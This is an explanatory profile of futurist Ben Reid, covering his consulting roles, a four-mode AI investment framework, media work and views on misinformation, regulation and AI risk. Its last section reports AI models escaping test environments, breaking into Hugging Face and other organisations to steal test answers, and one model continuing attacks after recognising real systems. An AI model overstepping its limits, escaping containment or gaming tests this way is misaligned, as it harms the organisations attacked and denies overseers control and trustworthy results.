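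He has also been an adviser in Beachheads, a network run by the government's export agency, New Zealand Trade and Enterprise. Its advisers are experienced business people who help exporters enter and grow in foreign markets. His speaker agency, Essential Talent, lists the role, as did the notes to a June 2023 BusinessDesk podcast, *What's in store for Aotearoa, with Kiwi futurist Ben Reid*. BusinessDesk is the better source because it was not selling his talks, but the notes are more than three years old. The March 2026 biography leaves Beachheads out, so he may no longer hold the role.

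Only Essential Talent lists Reid as a member of the Institute of Directors, the professional body for people who sit on boards. The institute has more than 10,500 members. None of the biographies mentions a board he currently serves on.

Essential Talent offers Reid for keynotes, executive briefings and board workshops, and lists past talks at Auckland University of Technology and at CogX, a technology festival in London. On 5 March 2026 he spoke at Philanthropy New Zealand's annual conference in Auckland. In August he told readers they might see him at the Council for International Development's conference in Wellington on 10 September.

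### Four modes of investment

Reid (2026), in *Four Modes of Enterprise AI Investment*, contrasted the enormous productivity gains that AI companies and their admirers promise online with the scepticism inside the organisations he advises. Senior people there ask what their rollout of Microsoft's Copilot assistant has earned, worry about security and cost, and often doubt that AI will affect profits at all. A chief AI officer has to turn the promises into a case that these sceptics will fund.

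Fast progress makes the case for investing in AI harder to argue. Reid cited an estimate by the research group METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. A company that built a project on an OpenAI model in April 2025 could have bought a far better one from Anthropic by November, but the cost of rebuilding and retraining could cancel the project's return, and by that reasoning there is always a financial case for waiting for the next model.

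Reid proposes that a company treat its AI strategy as a portfolio. The company runs several projects over different periods, states why it is investing in each and how it will measure success or failure, and keeps adjusting the balance. He sorts the projects by whether the company wants to grow or to protect what it already has, and by whether it mainly wants to help people do more or to make processes efficient enough to need fewer people. These two distinctions form a grid with four modes: adapt, augment, automate and transform.

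Reid published the grid on 26 January 2026 and kept the detailed definitions for paying subscribers. His essay in Moe's collection defines each mode in a phrase. The table sets those phrases beside example projects and measures for an imaginary accounting firm. The firm and the examples do not come from Reid.

| Mode | Reid's definition | Project at the imaginary firm | How the firm would judge it |
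|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | Information and risk management | Work out which services clients could soon do with their own AI, and set rules for handling client data | Share of income at risk |
| Augment | Workforce productivity | Give accountants an assistant that drafts letters and checks tax returns | Returns finished per accountant |
| Automate | Organisational efficiency | Have software sort bank transactions and prepare routine accounts | Staff hours per client |
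| Transform | New value opportunities | Sell weekly cash-flow forecasts to small shops that could never afford an accountant's time | Income from new customers |

On adaptation, Reid tells every service organisation to ask what value it will still add once its customers have the same AI agents. The accounting firm needs that answer before it spends much on the other projects. If its clients will soon prepare their own accounts, better tools for staff will only lower the cost of a service those clients no longer buy.

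The modes overlap in practice. An assistant that doubles an accountant's output is augmentation if the firm finds more clients and automation if it cuts staff. Managers can approve the software to serve more clients and then use it to cut staff, so employees can learn little about their jobs from the label. Reid has released the framework under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. No results from clients are known that would show whether companies using it invest any better.

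Also early in 2026, Memia described the consulting framework as having three axes: automation, augmentation and diffusion (the spread of AI through an organisation or an economy). The first two are also among the four modes, but diffusion is not. Reid wrote in January that the framework had gone through a series of iterations with clients, but he did not mention the three axes there. The four modes may have replaced the axes or may be used alongside them.

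His practical advice has become more cautious about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In late July 2026 he recommended in Memia that companies use agents freely for prototypes, then automate whatever works with conventional software and cheap, specialised models. Conventional software is easier to test because it follows fixed rules. He also said agents were overhyped in an undated podcast that he republished. In August he told Memia's readers that organisations must now work on strategy continuously, but warned them not to underestimate how much organisations want to carry on as they are.

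### The busy months after ChatGPT

*Memia speaking and media appearances roundup Jan-Jun 2023* (Reid, 2023) lists eleven appearances. Eight of them fell between 20 April and 29 June, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March.

Much of this work was explaining AI to business audiences. In March he joined managers from Woolworths and Westland Milk on a University of Canterbury panel. In May he opened a technology marketing conference for the third year running. In June he briefed board members and chairs for the leadership consultancy Kerridge & Partners. RNZ, the national public broadcaster, interviewed him in April about a song that used AI to imitate the rapper Drake, and again in May about the coming election.

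That May he was also a guest on The Hoon, a politics podcast, shortly after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and wanted to speak freely about its dangers. Reid's list gives the topics as the resignation, AI safety, regulation and brain-reading technology, but it does not show what Reid argued or whether he shared Hinton's fears.

BusinessDesk introduced Reid in June as "Aotearoa's leading futurist". He repeated this as "New Zealand's Leading Futurist", with a mock trademark sign and a laughing face, and called it the blind leading the blind. He also said it was flattering and he would take it. RNZ had reported a month earlier that he called himself a tech futurist, so his joke was more about "leading" than "futurist".

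RNZ's *Tech Tuesday with Ben Reid* covered AI around the release of his book in 2024, and Reid returned to BusinessDesk's podcast for *Aotearoa's tech future needs some big structural changes*. In April 2025 he republished a panel discussion in which he and two other guests criticised Elon Musk's drive to cut the US government and proposed other ways to make New Zealand's government more efficient.

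### Misinformation and regulation

Reid gave his clearest warning about misinformation in RNZ's *This election year, we need to brace ourselves for AI* (2023), about five months before the October vote. He expected the "industrial use of synthetic technology" to erode people's ability to tell real from fake online, and thought New Zealand's election would be a test before the American one in 2024. At a public event dated the day before the article, he called the risk a "denial of service attack on the truth", referring to attacks that flood a website with junk requests until real visitors cannot get through. The comparison suggests he feared the volume of fakes as well as any single convincing one.

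The National Party had already used the image generator Midjourney for its attack advertisements. Reid was not much worried by those, but he thought the practice could get out of control without proper policing and lead to American-style politics consisting only of attacks. He also told people to educate themselves rather than wait for governments to tighten the rules. This is sensible short-term advice, but voters who know that images can be fake still cannot check every one. Reid raised the harder problem of people acting in bad faith on platforms such as Telegram, but RNZ reported no solution from him.

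By August 2026 Reid doubted watermarking, one of the main technical remedies. Anthropic was adding hidden watermarks to text from new Claude models in response to European law. Reid expected tools for removing them to appear, and pointed out in Memia that a watermark identifies only the text that carries one, so all other text remains under suspicion. He also asked why it should matter that AI had written something. This does not contradict his position in 2023, when his concern was deception, but the question is convenient for him because his newsletter is now mostly AI-written.

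Reid's most specific request for regulation is about ownership and repair. In August 2026, after the United States banned imports of many foreign-made robots, he wrote in Memia that small countries like New Zealand would never do the same. He thought the best they could hope for was rules that made technology platforms support open-source hardware and software and gave owners a right to repair their devices. He suspected that intellectual property clauses in trade agreements would hinder such rules.

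These rules would give buyers more control, but they would not set safety standards for AI models. Reid has taken no known position on whether New Zealand should pass a general AI law, license powerful models or make developers liable for what their models do. The government's July 2025 AI strategy encouraged smaller businesses to adopt AI and contained no regulations, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?*. Reid is not known to have commented on that strategy, although the AI Forum had called for one while he led it. Early in 2026 he wondered whether technology would feature in that year's election. At the time of The Spinoff's article, only the Greens had released an AI policy.

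### The March 2026 essay

Moe, who also hosts the Seeds podcast, asked Reid for an essay on how businesses and charities should respond to AI. On 9 March, Reid gave his newsletter subscribers an unabridged version, *Changing Paradigms: From AI Situational Awareness to Agency* (Reid, 2026). He uses "situational awareness" to mean knowing what AI can do and "agency" to mean acting on that knowledge. He disclosed that he wrote the essay in a rapid exchange with AI agents, chatbots and image generators.

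Reid reported very different kinds of evidence on AI and jobs. The accounting firm PwC had found productivity growing three times as fast in industries exposed to AI, which could come from helping workers or from replacing them. An MIT study estimated that AI could already replace 11.7% of the US workforce, but did not measure how many workers employers had actually replaced. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, and the period it covers ends in 2027.

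Reid told organisations to form their own "hedged position" on the timing and scale of the disruption, and did not himself choose between gradual change and rapid job losses. His advice left more room for a bad outcome than the comparison with cars and blacksmiths he made in his AI Forum years.

He was more hopeful about New Zealand's readiness than he had been around the time of his book, when he told Dangerfield that the country's inherited institutions might not keep pace with technology. The essay cites a Microsoft ranking that put New Zealand seventh in the world for AI use in late 2025, at 40.5%, and AI Forum research in which adoption rose from 67% to 82% in six months. Reid counted high use, a compact economy and new frameworks for Māori control of Māori data as advantages. He added that high use could bring economic disruption to New Zealand earlier than elsewhere.

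Reid's earlier doubt was about politics, law and government, so high use of AI does not settle it. He cited a finding from the consultancy Deloitte that, even among organisations, only one in five had mature governance for autonomous AI agents. Deciding who is responsible for an agent's mistakes takes an organisation much longer than it takes a person to start using a chatbot.

The essay also argues that "standing still is not a neutral choice", because each month of delay widens the gap with organisations that are learning to manage AI. In January Reid had explained why waiting for a better model could save money. The two points are compatible if skills in planning and checking AI work carry over from one model to the next, which is plausible. But he offered no evidence that late starters fail to catch up, and he sells help to organisations that decide not to wait.

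### AI risk and superintelligence

Reid's darkest warnings in 2023 were about the environment, and his review of that year put climate change and biodiversity collapse ahead of AI. Writing about climate and wildlife agreements, he said global governance was failing because democracy gives too little weight to nature and the future. He half-joked that there was "at least a sporting chance" that someone would soon ask an AI to solve climate change safely, and succeed.

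Reid has a long-standing interest in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but is sceptical of investors betting on it. In August 2026 he wrote in Memia that he thinks about AI mainly in terms of Darwinian evolution, where intelligence is one of many traits that aid survival. He wrote that one could equally argue that more intelligence might soon bring only small competitive gains, and that energy efficiency, resistance to solar flares or public acceptance could matter more. This argument is a reason to doubt the share prices of AI companies, but it does not show that very capable systems would be safe.

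That summer, Reid commented on a real case in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. The models took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. Reid called the episode primarily a PR exercise by two companies preparing to sell shares to the public. He was also cynical about a letter from over 1,300 AI company employees who wanted tools for slowing AI development if necessary. He thought most of them were sincere but naïve, and doubted that Chinese companies would join in. He responded to fears that humans could not restrain AI by saying that someone could switch off the data centre.

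The companies' plans to sell shares may explain how they handled the publicity, but not the break-ins. Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI noticed it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares to sell, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 122 test runs, as Reid's newsletter reported a week later. A power switch is also of little use until someone notices the problem, and by then the OpenAI models were also working from other companies' computers.

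In the same later issue of Memia, Reid argued that people treat AI safety as a problem of "alignment", or getting a model to pursue what its makers intend, but that securing infrastructure and supply chains is equally part of it and perhaps more urgent. The incidents partly support him. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of its test through a misconfigured network.

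Reid has not said how he thinks developers should align their models, or whether they should slow down until they can. The Anthropic case suggests that secure networks are not enough. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that it had reached real systems, while a newer research model stopped unprompted.
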